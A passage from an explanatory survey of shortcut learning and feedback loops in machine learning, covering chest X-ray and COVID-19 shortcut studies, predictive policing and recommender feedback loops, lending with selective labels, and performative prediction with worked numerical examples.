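| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
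| Objects, from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife, at a new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Objects, in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

### Whether the selection explains the result

A negative correlation in a subset of images chosen to have one could be due to chance. With enough images, the better models will happen to misclassify some of them more often than the worse models do. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore used 60% of the models to choose the images, 20% to tune the method and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlation. Coincidences among the first group of models should not recur in the last. The chest X-ray correlation also stayed negative, though its strength changed, when the models used for selection and those used for testing had entirely different architectures.

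They also compared OODSelect with random subsets and with the images that the most models got wrong. These are the correlations for chest X-rays:

| Images selected | OODSelect | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

(The paper's appendix, the source of these figures, gives −0.46 for 55,000 images instead of −0.60. Its standard error is 0.14.)

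Random subsets behave like the full dataset, so taking a smaller sample does not produce the effect. Difficulty doesn't explain the chest X-ray result either, at least for large subsets. Difficulty is harder to rule out for the tumour slides from hospital 5, where the 5,000 hardest images had a correlation of −0.44 and the 5,000 chosen by OODSelect had −0.43.

These checks make it unlikely that the chest X-ray result is an accident of selection, but they do not establish its cause. The five collections had different annotation guidelines. A model that follows the guidelines of its training data more closely would score better on data from the same source and could score worse on MIMIC-CXR without using any shortcut. The subset is also hard to describe. It differs from the full set in sex, race and the presence of medical devices, but often only slightly. For example, a label for miscellaneous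 pleural conditions applied to 68% of the subset and 61% of all images.

A negative correlation also does not show how much accuracy is lost. Average accuracy over all the images rises with held-out accuracy, so each point lost on the 55,000 images must come with a gain of more than about 3.3 points on the other 16,433. The loss on the subset could therefore be consistent but small. Still, the result undermines the inference that harmful shortcuts are rare because accuracy on the line holds, since the line would look much the same if they were common.

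*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for predicting a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data fail when those data contain different proportions of subgroups defined by a strong spurious correlation. The methods did much better on subgroups without a strong spurious correlation.

### The COVID-19 X-ray models

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a network to find out what it had learned. Their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

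The COVID-19 images and the other images came from different places, as they had in the earlier groups' work. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from the NIH hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The network did well on held-out images from these sources but lost about half its predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

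The external test showed that there was a problem but didn't identify the cause. DeGrave and colleagues first ruled out some other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The original network still had it when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which suggests that a difference in the meaning of the label was not the cause.

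They then looked for the features the network used. Maps of influential pixels often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. To test the effect of the letters, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image fell by a factor of almost 280, much more than after swaps of random patches of the same size. They also tested the position of the shoulders, which tended to be in the top corners of the positive images. Moving the shoulders of a patient without COVID-19 to those corners raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

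The network's remaining performance in Valencia may come partly from shortcuts that work in both places. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original one. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. Their evidence for this is less direct than their evidence for the role of the letters, because the experiments show that these other shortcuts were available but don't measure how much each contributed to the external score.

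Taking the positive and negative images from more similar sources did not solve the problem. A network trained on the Valencia data, where both came from the same region, also did well on held-out images from that dataset and badly on the other dataset. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

A review one year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcut learning as a major reason. The paper offers software that checks X-ray collections before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests a dataset for one suspected shortcut at a time, using classifiers that each respond to a single property, such as sharpness. If a classifier can separate positive images from negative ones, the dataset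 contains that shortcut. The classifiers found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A dataset can pass these tests and still contain a shortcut for which nobody has built a classifier.

### Attribution maps

An *attribution map* scores each part of an input by its influence on a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues learned about the side markers from such maps, but they had to inspect the images and then test their interpretation. Newer tools try to summarise the maps for a whole dataset.

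Bolaños and colleagues silence short stretches of an audio recording, or add noise to them, to find which ones most affect the classifier's output. Six audio-language models describe these stretches, and a language model extracts the themes that recur across 30 clips. Their tool keeps a theme if at least three of the six audio-language models support it.

Four of the five classifiers trained with an extra sound had learned to rely on it. The tool identified the sound for three of them (laughter, male speech and female speech). For the fourth, which used wind to recognise birds, it reported only "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the clips to find the cause. It also made mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion. The researchers had planted the shortcuts and knew the correct answers, so three out of four is not an estimate of how many unknown shortcuts the tool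 would find in an ordinary dataset.

*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) compares maps of important image regions from three models: the model under examination, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts a known attribute such as sex. A region counts as evidence of a shortcut if it is important to the predictions of both the first and third models beyond what the reference model would explain. The method then groups images with similar patterns. In a task of recognising blond hair, nine of the ten most typical images in one group showed men and eight showed blond people. The examined model got nine of the ten wrong. Blond men had been rare in its training data.

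The maps were less reliable at showing what causes errors. Covering the supposed shortcut regions should have reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups. It did on chest X-rays, but on Waterbirds the gap grew. Covering part of an image also makes it unlike the training images, which complicates the test. The method requires a suspected attribute and a balanced dataset, so it is better at locating a known shortcut than at discovering a new one. Anyone with that dataset could also use the reference model, which had a smaller accuracy gap in every case.

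Tools for inspecting a model can rely on spurious correlations, just as the model can. A *concept probe* is a small classifier that detects a concept, such as stripes, from a network's internal activity. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it detects the right concept.

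### Searching for failing subgroups

Another approach is to look for groups of examples on which the model behaves differently. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looks for the training examples that contradict a network's shortcut. Once the network has memorised these examples, its errors no longer reveal them, but a small, fixed disturbance of the input changes its answer for them much more often than for the rest. Rebalancing the training data according to this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with the true group labels. The signal identifies unusual examples but not what they have in common.

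*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that examines vision-language models used for image search and produces readable descriptions. A captioning model describes every image, and a language model extracts the people, objects and attributes that the captions mention. The tool then compares how often each term appears in the top search results with how often it appears in the whole collection.

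When the query was "person", for instance, captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among the top results of the model AIMv2 than in the full set of faces. The difference was 16.8 points in a second set of faces. Across several models, 14 of 15 such associations had the same direction in both sets. The terms the tool found also predicted which images a model would rank highly, with an average AUROC of 0.93.

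The captioning model makes mistakes of its own. If it mentions an attribute in a share α of the images that have it and a share β of those that don't, then on average

observed difference = (α − β) · true difference

With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points would appear as 12. The direction is right whenever α is greater than β. Both results assume that the captioning model has the same error rates for the top results as for other images. If it mentioned smiles more readily in well-lit portraits, and the search model ranked such portraits higher, the tool could report a nonexistent preference for smiling. Captions also omit anything people do not normally describe, such as the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied.

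### Editing one feature

Changing a single feature gives more direct evidence that a model uses it, as when DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers. *UNMASK* automates this for text. A language model proposes patterns and writes each as a short program, such as one that checks whether a sentence contains "never". The tool keeps patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, and the tool measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

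The tool found ten patterns in a task where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, used nine of them, and that RoBERTa, a more extensively trained version, used six. One pattern that neither model used was strongly linked to a label, with an odds ratio of 10. A correlation in the data therefore does not prove that a model relies on it, and two models trained on the same data can rely on different correlations.

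On a set of online comments, the tool's patterns covered six of the eight labeled identity groups but missed men and women. The tool cannot find shortcuts that are hard to express as a simple program, such as topic or style. Its edits are also imperfect, since only 94 of 100 accepted edits in one check preserved the correct answer. When a sentence contained several patterns, the tool usually removed them together, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

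## Loops in which a model selects its own future data

Selective labels can bias a model even if nobody retrains it. Retraining can turn that bias into a feedback loop, because the model's decisions affect which cases train the next version. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) calls this a *direct feedback loop*. In a *hidden feedback loop*, two systems affect each other through the world. On a shopping page, for example, one system might choose the products and another the reviews beside them. A change to the product system alters which reviews people click on, and therefore the data that train the review system. The two systems can belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's model can change that firm's trades, and a rival's model then reacts to the changed market.

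Sculley and colleagues consider hidden loops harder than direct ones, because a direct loop is a statistical problem that researchers know how to study. Both kinds are harder to detect when they develop gradually, for instance because a company seldom updates its model.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 27 papers and sorted loops into five types by what a decision changes. All five can occur in lending.

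| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward | People who expect a rejection stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics | A loan changes someone's ability to repay |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Repaying a loan raises a credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | Rejected applicants have no repayment record |
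| Outcome | The outcome itself | A higher interest rate makes default more likely |

The model loop is the direct loop described above. A sampling loop also affects future data, but through people's choices. Voice assistants, for example, have worked better for native speakers than for non-native speakers. If non-native speakers stop using one, its maker receives fewer recordings of them, and the next version may serve them even worse. Pagan and colleagues note that this is hard to detect because the people who left no longer supply data.

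### Police patrols and the urn model

In a hypothetical city, two districts have equal crime, but police records list 11 incidents in district A and 9 in district B. Each day, the department sends its only patrol to the district with more recorded incidents, and the patrol logs one incident there. After 100 days, the records show 111 incidents in A and 9 in B, so 92.5% of recorded crime is in A. If the department forecast each day that the next recorded incident would be in A, checking those forecasts against new records would show 100% accuracy.

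Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a less extreme rule, which sends patrols in proportion to past records. They represent the records as an urn containing one ball per incident, with a colour for each district. Each day, someone draws a ball at random, the patrol goes to that district, and the ball returns to the urn. If the patrol finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. With n_A and n_B balls, and a chance λ_A or λ_B of finding a crime on a visit, the probability that the next new ball belongs to district A is

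n_A·λ_A / (n_A·λ_A + n_B·λ_B)

If the two districts have equal crime, this is A's current share of the records. The long-run share is then a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting counts. For counts of 11 and 9, the average is 55%, and 95% of the draws lie between about 34% and 76%. On average, the initial imbalance neither grows nor shrinks. But A's share settles at a level that depends on the starting counts and chance early on, so the department never learns that the districts have equal crime.

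If one district has more crime, its share approaches 100%, even when the chances of finding a crime are 11% and 10%. The approach can be very slow. If we ignore chance and start from ten records in each district, the district with more crime would need about 20,000 records before it had twice as many as the other, which would take roughly 800 years at one patrol a day.

Larger differences in crime rates affect patrols sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and removed old records at random. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the area with the higher rate, although it had only 57% of the incidents.

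Police records also contain crimes that residents report, wherever the patrols are. Suppose such reports match the true crime rates and count as much as the incidents that patrols discover. If x is A's share of the records, it settles where

x = λ_A(1 + x) / [λ_A(1 + x) + λ_B(2 − x)]

For the same two areas of Oakland, this gives 60%, close to the true 57%. For two districts with equal crime it gives exactly 50%, whatever the starting counts. Accurate reports therefore weaken the loop considerably, but real reporting rates vary between areas and types of crime. In a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, districts where victims reported fewer crimes received fewer predicted hotspots, regardless of how much crime they had.

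Ensign and colleagues correct the feedback loop by discarding some of the incidents that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department drops 90% of the incidents they find there and 10% of those found in B. The kept incidents are then proportional to 0.9 × 0.1 × λ_A and 0.1 × 0.9 × λ_B, so the effect of the patrols cancels out. In simulations, this worked for both the urn and PredPol, a commercial crime prediction program, though PredPol's predictions remained noisy. The correction changes only the program's inputs, so a police department could apply it without access to the code. It assumes that patrols discover crime at the true rate in each area.

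### Simulations with city data

PredPol predicts the crime rate in each small square of a map as a constant background rate plus a temporary increase after each recorded crime, somewhat like aftershocks following an earthquake. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied the published algorithm to drug crime records from Oakland. The police had made about 200 times more drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere, but estimates from a national health survey suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread. PredPol would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

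The existing records produced that disparity without a loop. To simulate one, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever PredPol sent them. When they fed the extra incidents back into the algorithm, the predicted difference between targeted and other places kept growing. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) argues that this result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong, because the algorithm would make even representative data unrepresentative. But the size of the effect depends on the assumed 20%, and Oakland's police never used the software. Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports that they turned it down, and that nearby Richmond and Milpitas cancelled their contracts.

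A simulation of Baltimore found a less regular pattern. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used the city's real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols under PredPol and under hot spots policing, an older method that sends patrols to areas where past crimes were densest. Each method ran in eight settings, which differed in the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any of it. The table shows in how many settings each inequality grew.

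| | PredPol | Hot spots, last month's records | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality of patrols between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Gap in police share between Black and White neighbourhoods | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The same gap relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The older method therefore had a loop too, and PredPol was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days. But inequalities generally grew faster under PredPol, so the ranking could reverse over a longer period. Racial gaps shrank when patrols first concentrated on one group's neighbourhoods and then shifted towards the other's, so the gaps might have grown again later. PredPol shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used data only on aggravated assaults, but mostly towards White ones when it used data on all crimes.

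Semsar and colleagues treated the recorded crimes as all the crimes that had occurred, and assumed that patrols did not deter crime. The second assumption leaves out deterrence, which could counteract the loop.

### Policing tools in use

The best field evidence comes from two studies of PredPol. In Los Angeles, between 2011 and 2013, officers in three police divisions received a daily map of 20 small areas to patrol. Each day's map came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial composition of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the mapped areas on algorithm days, but arrests per crime there were no higher.

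The tool used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from the public. Brantingham and colleagues argue that results could be worse for a tool that relied on arrests or on crimes where officers have more discretion. Two of the three researchers had helped develop PredPol's algorithm. More fundamentally, the trial could not measure a long-term loop, because the two methods alternated within the same divisions and any distortion that one caused in the crime records would have affected the other as well.

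*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studies a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the software's inputs, which changed the areas on the patrol maps. PredPol kept calculating the old areas without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare places of similar predicted risk with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 mapped areas. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents.

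These effects imply loops in opposite directions. If patrols prevent burglaries, fewer burglaries are recorded and the predicted risk falls. But if patrols lead to more recorded traffic offences, a model trained on those offences would send more patrols to the same place. The tool that Jabri studied used serious crimes, so its loop may have been self-limiting. The patrols still widened racial disparities in arrests, both for traffic incidents and for serious violent crimes, where arrests of white people fell.

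More patrols can lead to more arrests. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study that tracked officers' phones for ten months and estimated that differences in exposure to police may explain about half of the racial disparities in arrests. The study did not involve prediction software.

Independent tests of crime prediction software are rare because vendors have not released their raw data (The Markup, 2021). The Markup, a news outlet, obtained PredPol's predictions from an unsecured server. Its article *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* reports that in Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighbourhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. Across 38 cities, it tended to target low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A feedback loop could explain this pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often people report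 it.

Predictive policing software probably created no feedback loop in at least one city, Plainfield, New Jersey, where officials said they had never used its predictions to direct patrols. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield with later crime reports and found that fewer than 100 matched.

PredPol, by then called Geolitica, planned to close at the end of 2023 and move its customers to ResourceRouter, a patrol product that SoundThinking still lists (SoundThinking, 2026). Spitler (2026), in *Fighting Pre-Crime?*, reports that Palantir also markets its Gotham platform to police as a way to pinpoint likely crime locations. No one has yet published a measurement of a policing loop over several years of real use.

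### Recommender systems

A recommender system, which chooses items such as songs, products or news articles for each user, learns mostly from reactions to its own choices. Suppose two articles are equally appealing, so that 10% of the people who notice each article click on it. If 60% of visitors notice the top position and 20% notice the second, the top article gets 6 clicks per 100 visitors and the other gets 2. A system that ranks articles by clicks will keep the first one at the top. Dividing each article's clicks by its chance of being noticed gives 10 for both, which removes this *position effect*. Popularity can cause a similar problem, since a new item has no clicks and may never appear.

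Simulations suggest that such loops can make people's choices more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates systems that retrain on data from users who have already seen recommendations. Users' behaviour became more uniform, but this did not benefit them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models users whose interests change in response to what they see. In this model, interests could drift to extremes, though random exploration and a growing pool of items slowed the drift.

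*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) simulated several recommender systems on several datasets. The variety of items each person consumed declined over time in every case. Following recommendations more often changed the initial level of variety more than the rate of decline.

A loop can also change who uses the platform. Pagan and colleagues simulated 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size, one of which was less interested in a particular item. Users who did not receive a recommendation left, and new users tended to belong to whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 people to 89. This result depends heavily on the assumptions about who leaves and who joins.

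Experiments on live platforms have had more mixed results. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) compared personalised recommendations on a news site with the existing system, which weighted popularity heavily. Personalisation lowered all three measures of popularity bias. The bias was greatest among the least active readers, about whom the site presumably knew least. Personalisation can therefore weaken a popularity loop, at least during a single test and compared with a system that already favours popular articles.

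*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a system can get stuck with mistaken estimates of its users' preferences. In a field experiment, an intervention forced a recommender to take in fresh data about its users, which allowed it to correct such estimates. This suggests that its usual data had not been enough.

### Rejected loan applicants

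Suppose a lender earns $100 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $500 otherwise. The lender breaks even when 83.3% of borrowers repay, so it rejects any type of applicant whose estimated repayment rate is lower.

Now suppose that 90% of applicants of a certain type would repay, but the lender has made only ten loans to them. There is a 26% chance that two or more of the ten default, which would put the lender's estimate of the repayment rate at 80% or less. The lender then stops lending to them, gets no further data and never corrects its mistake. An overestimate is easier to correct. If only 70% would repay but nine of the first ten do, the lender keeps lending and soon sees more defaults.

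Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too favourable and preserve those that are too harsh. The lender's usual measures do not show this, because its held-out test contains only people who received loans and rejecting good applicants does not raise the default rate. A sampling loop may make the problem worse if people who expect a rejection stop applying.

### Remedies and their costs

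*Random exploration* means sometimes choosing an option that the model would not have chosen, to learn what happens. The lender above could make 100 test loans to applicants it now rejects. If 90% repay, it earns $4,000, and its estimate of the repayment rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If only 70% repay, it loses $8,000, as much as it would earn from 200 loans at a 90% repayment rate. The 30 borrowers who default are also harmed. In medicine or policing, random choices may mainly harm people who never agreed to the experiment.

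*Bandit algorithms* are designed to reduce this loss by exploring more where the system is uncertain and the possible gain is large. Sculley and colleagues call them the theoretically correct solution to direct loops, but warn that they may not scale to very large numbers of possible actions. But they can work on large platforms. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) tested one on podcast recommendations, where new shows have little data and their long-term value takes about two months to observe. The algorithm used early signs of engagement to decide which new shows to recommend more often. Over 60 days, listener activity per recommendation of a new show was higher than under the existing system.

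Exploration removes the distortion only if the analysis accounts for the exploration. Suppose the hypothetical police department flips a coin to choose the district on 20 of its 100 days, and the coin picks each district ten times. The patrol visits A on 90 days and B on 10, so the records now contain 101 incidents in A and 19 in B, and A still has 84% of recorded crime.

*Weighting by the probability of selection* corrects this by dividing each new incident by the chance that a patrol would visit its district. This gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B, so the weighted crime totals are equal. Ensign and colleagues' correction has the same effect on average, but would keep only about 18 of the 100 new incidents. Weighting keeps them all, but rare choices make its estimates unstable. Each incident in B counts as ten, so a single extra one would raise B's total by 10%. Weighting could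 not have corrected the data from the original rule, which gave B no chance of a patrol.

The method also requires a reliable record of those chances. Keeping one is simple for a website that logs its own random choices, but harder when people can override the model. The Markup asked 38 police departments for data on patrols of predicted areas, and only Plainfield's supplied more than one day's worth.

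The third remedy is to *keep some data free of the model's influence*. The department could estimate crime from its 20 coin-flip days alone, which show ten incidents in each district. This needs no weights, but it leaves out 80% of the new data. A recommender could show a small random group of users items that it had not selected for them, and use their responses for training or as an unbiased test. Those users get worse recommendations, and a small group provides little data on rare items. Hidden loops can also influence their responses, since they may hear about a song from friends who got it as a recommendation.

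## Loops in which predictions change the outcomes they predict

Some predictions change the outcomes they predict. A prediction of default is *self-fulfilling* if it leads to a higher interest rate that makes the borrower more likely to default, as in the outcome loop described earlier. A navigation app's prediction that a road will be fastest is *self-defeating* if the app sends thousands of drivers there and the road fills up. By contrast, a lender that rejects good applicants loses information about them but doesn't change how likely they were to repay.

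Both are examples of *performative prediction*, in which deploying a model changes the distribution it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduced the concept to machine learning. The name comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance such as "I promise" performs an action instead of describing one (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

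### Retraining and the stable point

Ordinary training assumes a fixed distribution of inputs and outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

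Developers rarely know the distribution map. They usually deploy a model, collect new data and retrain:

θₜ₊₁ = arg min over θ of the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

These can be different models, as an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose a bank has two types of applicant, and without a model 70% of the risky type and 30% of the safe type would default. A model predicts a default rate of 50% plus θ for the risky type and 50% minus θ for the safe type. The interest rates based on those predictions then raise the risky type's true default rate by 0.2θ and lower the safe type's by the same amount.

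The first model predicts that 70% of borrowers of the risky type will default, but once the bank uses it, 74% do. Repeated retraining raises the prediction to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where predictions and outcomes agree.

| | Predicted default rate, risky type | Actual default rate, risky type | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
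| Optimal model | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model, meaning the one with the lowest prediction error, exaggerates the risk. The exaggeration adds some error, but it also pushes the two groups further apart, which makes individual defaults easier to predict and reduces the error by more. Lower prediction error does not imply that borrowers or the bank are better off.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

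ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the world reacts to the model. If the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data distribution moves by at most ε. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. Retraining converges if people react weakly enough to a change in the model, compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, the distance shrinks to a fifth of its previous value each round.

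Without these assumptions, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose an app predicts how congested a road will be, from 0 to 1. If the prediction is below one half, everyone takes the road and congestion is 1. Otherwise, everyone avoids it and congestion is 0. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever, and each one is completely wrong.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a recent result by Farina and Perdomo that avoids this problem by choosing at random among several models. Their method reaches an approximately stable mixture for any distribution map. In the road example, the app could switch at random between predicting 0.5 and just under 0.5. The road would be empty half the time and full half the time, and no single prediction would do better on those outcomes. But the predictions would be useless to drivers,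 so stability alone does not guarantee useful predictions.

The optimal model is harder to find than a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that checking stability requires only the data that one model produces, whereas checking optimality requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable and optimal models are within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data.

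*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proved that the only stable point can be the worst possible model, even when retraining converges to it. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, between −1 and 1, and its loss is ½θ² − zθ, where z is the outcome. Deploying the model makes z equal to 0.75θ. Retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to 0, where the loss is 0. Every other value of θ gives a lower loss, −0.25θ². The loss function is artificial, but the example shows that convergence does not guarantee a good model.

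### When the model has a large influence

On a video platform, the model's influence may be too strong for the convergence condition to hold, because people tend to watch what the platform shows them. In July 2026, Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* examined what retraining does in such cases. In his simplest model, the average outcome is

average of Y given X = α·f*(X) + β·h(X)

where h is the deployed model's prediction and f* is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model, such as a video's quality. The constants α and β are the strengths of the two influences. (This β has nothing to do with the one in the convergence condition.) With squared error as the loss, each new model predicts the average outcome under the previous one:

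fₜ₊₁ = α·f* + β·fₜ

If β is between −1 and 1, the predictions settle at α/(1 − β)·f* with repeated retraining. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.9, and a video has a quality score f* of 10 minutes. Then 2 minutes of its viewing time do not depend on the model. If the first prediction is 2 minutes, the next two are 3.8 and 5.4, and the predictions eventually settle at 20 minutes, which is twice the quality score and ten times the part that does not depend on the model.

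When the predicted watch time is 20 minutes, people watch the video for an average of 20 minutes, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. The prediction matches the average outcome exactly, so an accuracy check finds no error and does not reveal that 18 of the 20 minutes come from the platform's own promotion of the video.

If β is 1.1, each prediction adds more viewing time than it forecasts, and retraining diverges. (Real viewing time has a limit, so the equation would eventually stop applying.) Hardt's solution is to add a penalty, δ·f², to the loss. The update becomes

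fₜ₊₁ = (α·f* + β·fₜ)/(1 + δ)

and converges to α/(1 + δ − β)·f* as long as β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the predictions settle at 0.5f*, or 5 minutes for this video. They no longer match the outcome, since people watch for 0.2 × 10 + 1.1 × 5 = 7.5 minutes.

Hardt emphasises that the predictions remain proportional to f*, so they still rank videos by quality. If only the ranking matters, a platform can instead rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. He proves that this also recovers the ranking for any positive β, from almost any starting point.

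The ranking result depends on β being the same for every video. Hardt also analyses the case where β varies, in which the ranking can be wrong. Suppose video A has 2 minutes of model-independent viewing time and a β of 0.9, perhaps because its thumbnail benefits more from a prominent position, while video B has 4 minutes and a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, A settles at 2/0.1 = 20 minutes and B at 4/0.5 = 8. Both predictions are accurate, but A stays ranked above B despite having less model-independent viewing time. A penalty of 0.5 changes the values to 3.3 and 4 minutes, which restores the correct order.

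Two rounds of retraining are enough to reveal β. Subtracting one update from the next cancels the stable signal, leaving

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = β/(1 + δ) · (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

Suppose there is no penalty and three successive models predict 10, 11 and 11.9 minutes. The changes are 1 and 0.9 minutes, so β is 0.9/1 = 0.9. The model-independent part is 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2 minutes, and the stable point is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes. The platform can therefore calculate where retraining will settle from these three predictions.

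This calculation assumes that the outcome follows the equation, that there is enough data to ignore sampling error, that each round of training finds the best possible model, and that every kind of video keeps appearing in the data. Most importantly, it assumes that the stable signal and β stay constant. If the model-independent part rose from 2 to 2.2 minutes before the second round, the third prediction would be 12.1, and the calculation would give a β of 1.1, wrongly implying that retraining will diverge.

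Hardt's results are mathematical, and he does not test them on a real platform. He also applies them to language models trained on their own output, the subject of the next section.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Doctors use predictions to decide whom to treat, and treatment changes the outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can make patients worse off while its AUROC rises.

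Their main example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it decides to treat only those with a predicted survival of at least six months. The prediction model uses the tumour's growth rate, because patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

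Suppose slow and fast tumours are equally common, and withdrawing treatment from patients with fast tumours halves their survival.

| | Survival, slow tumours | Survival, fast tumours | Average survival | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Doctors treat only slow tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUROC rises because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart, which makes growth rate a better predictor of who survives. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

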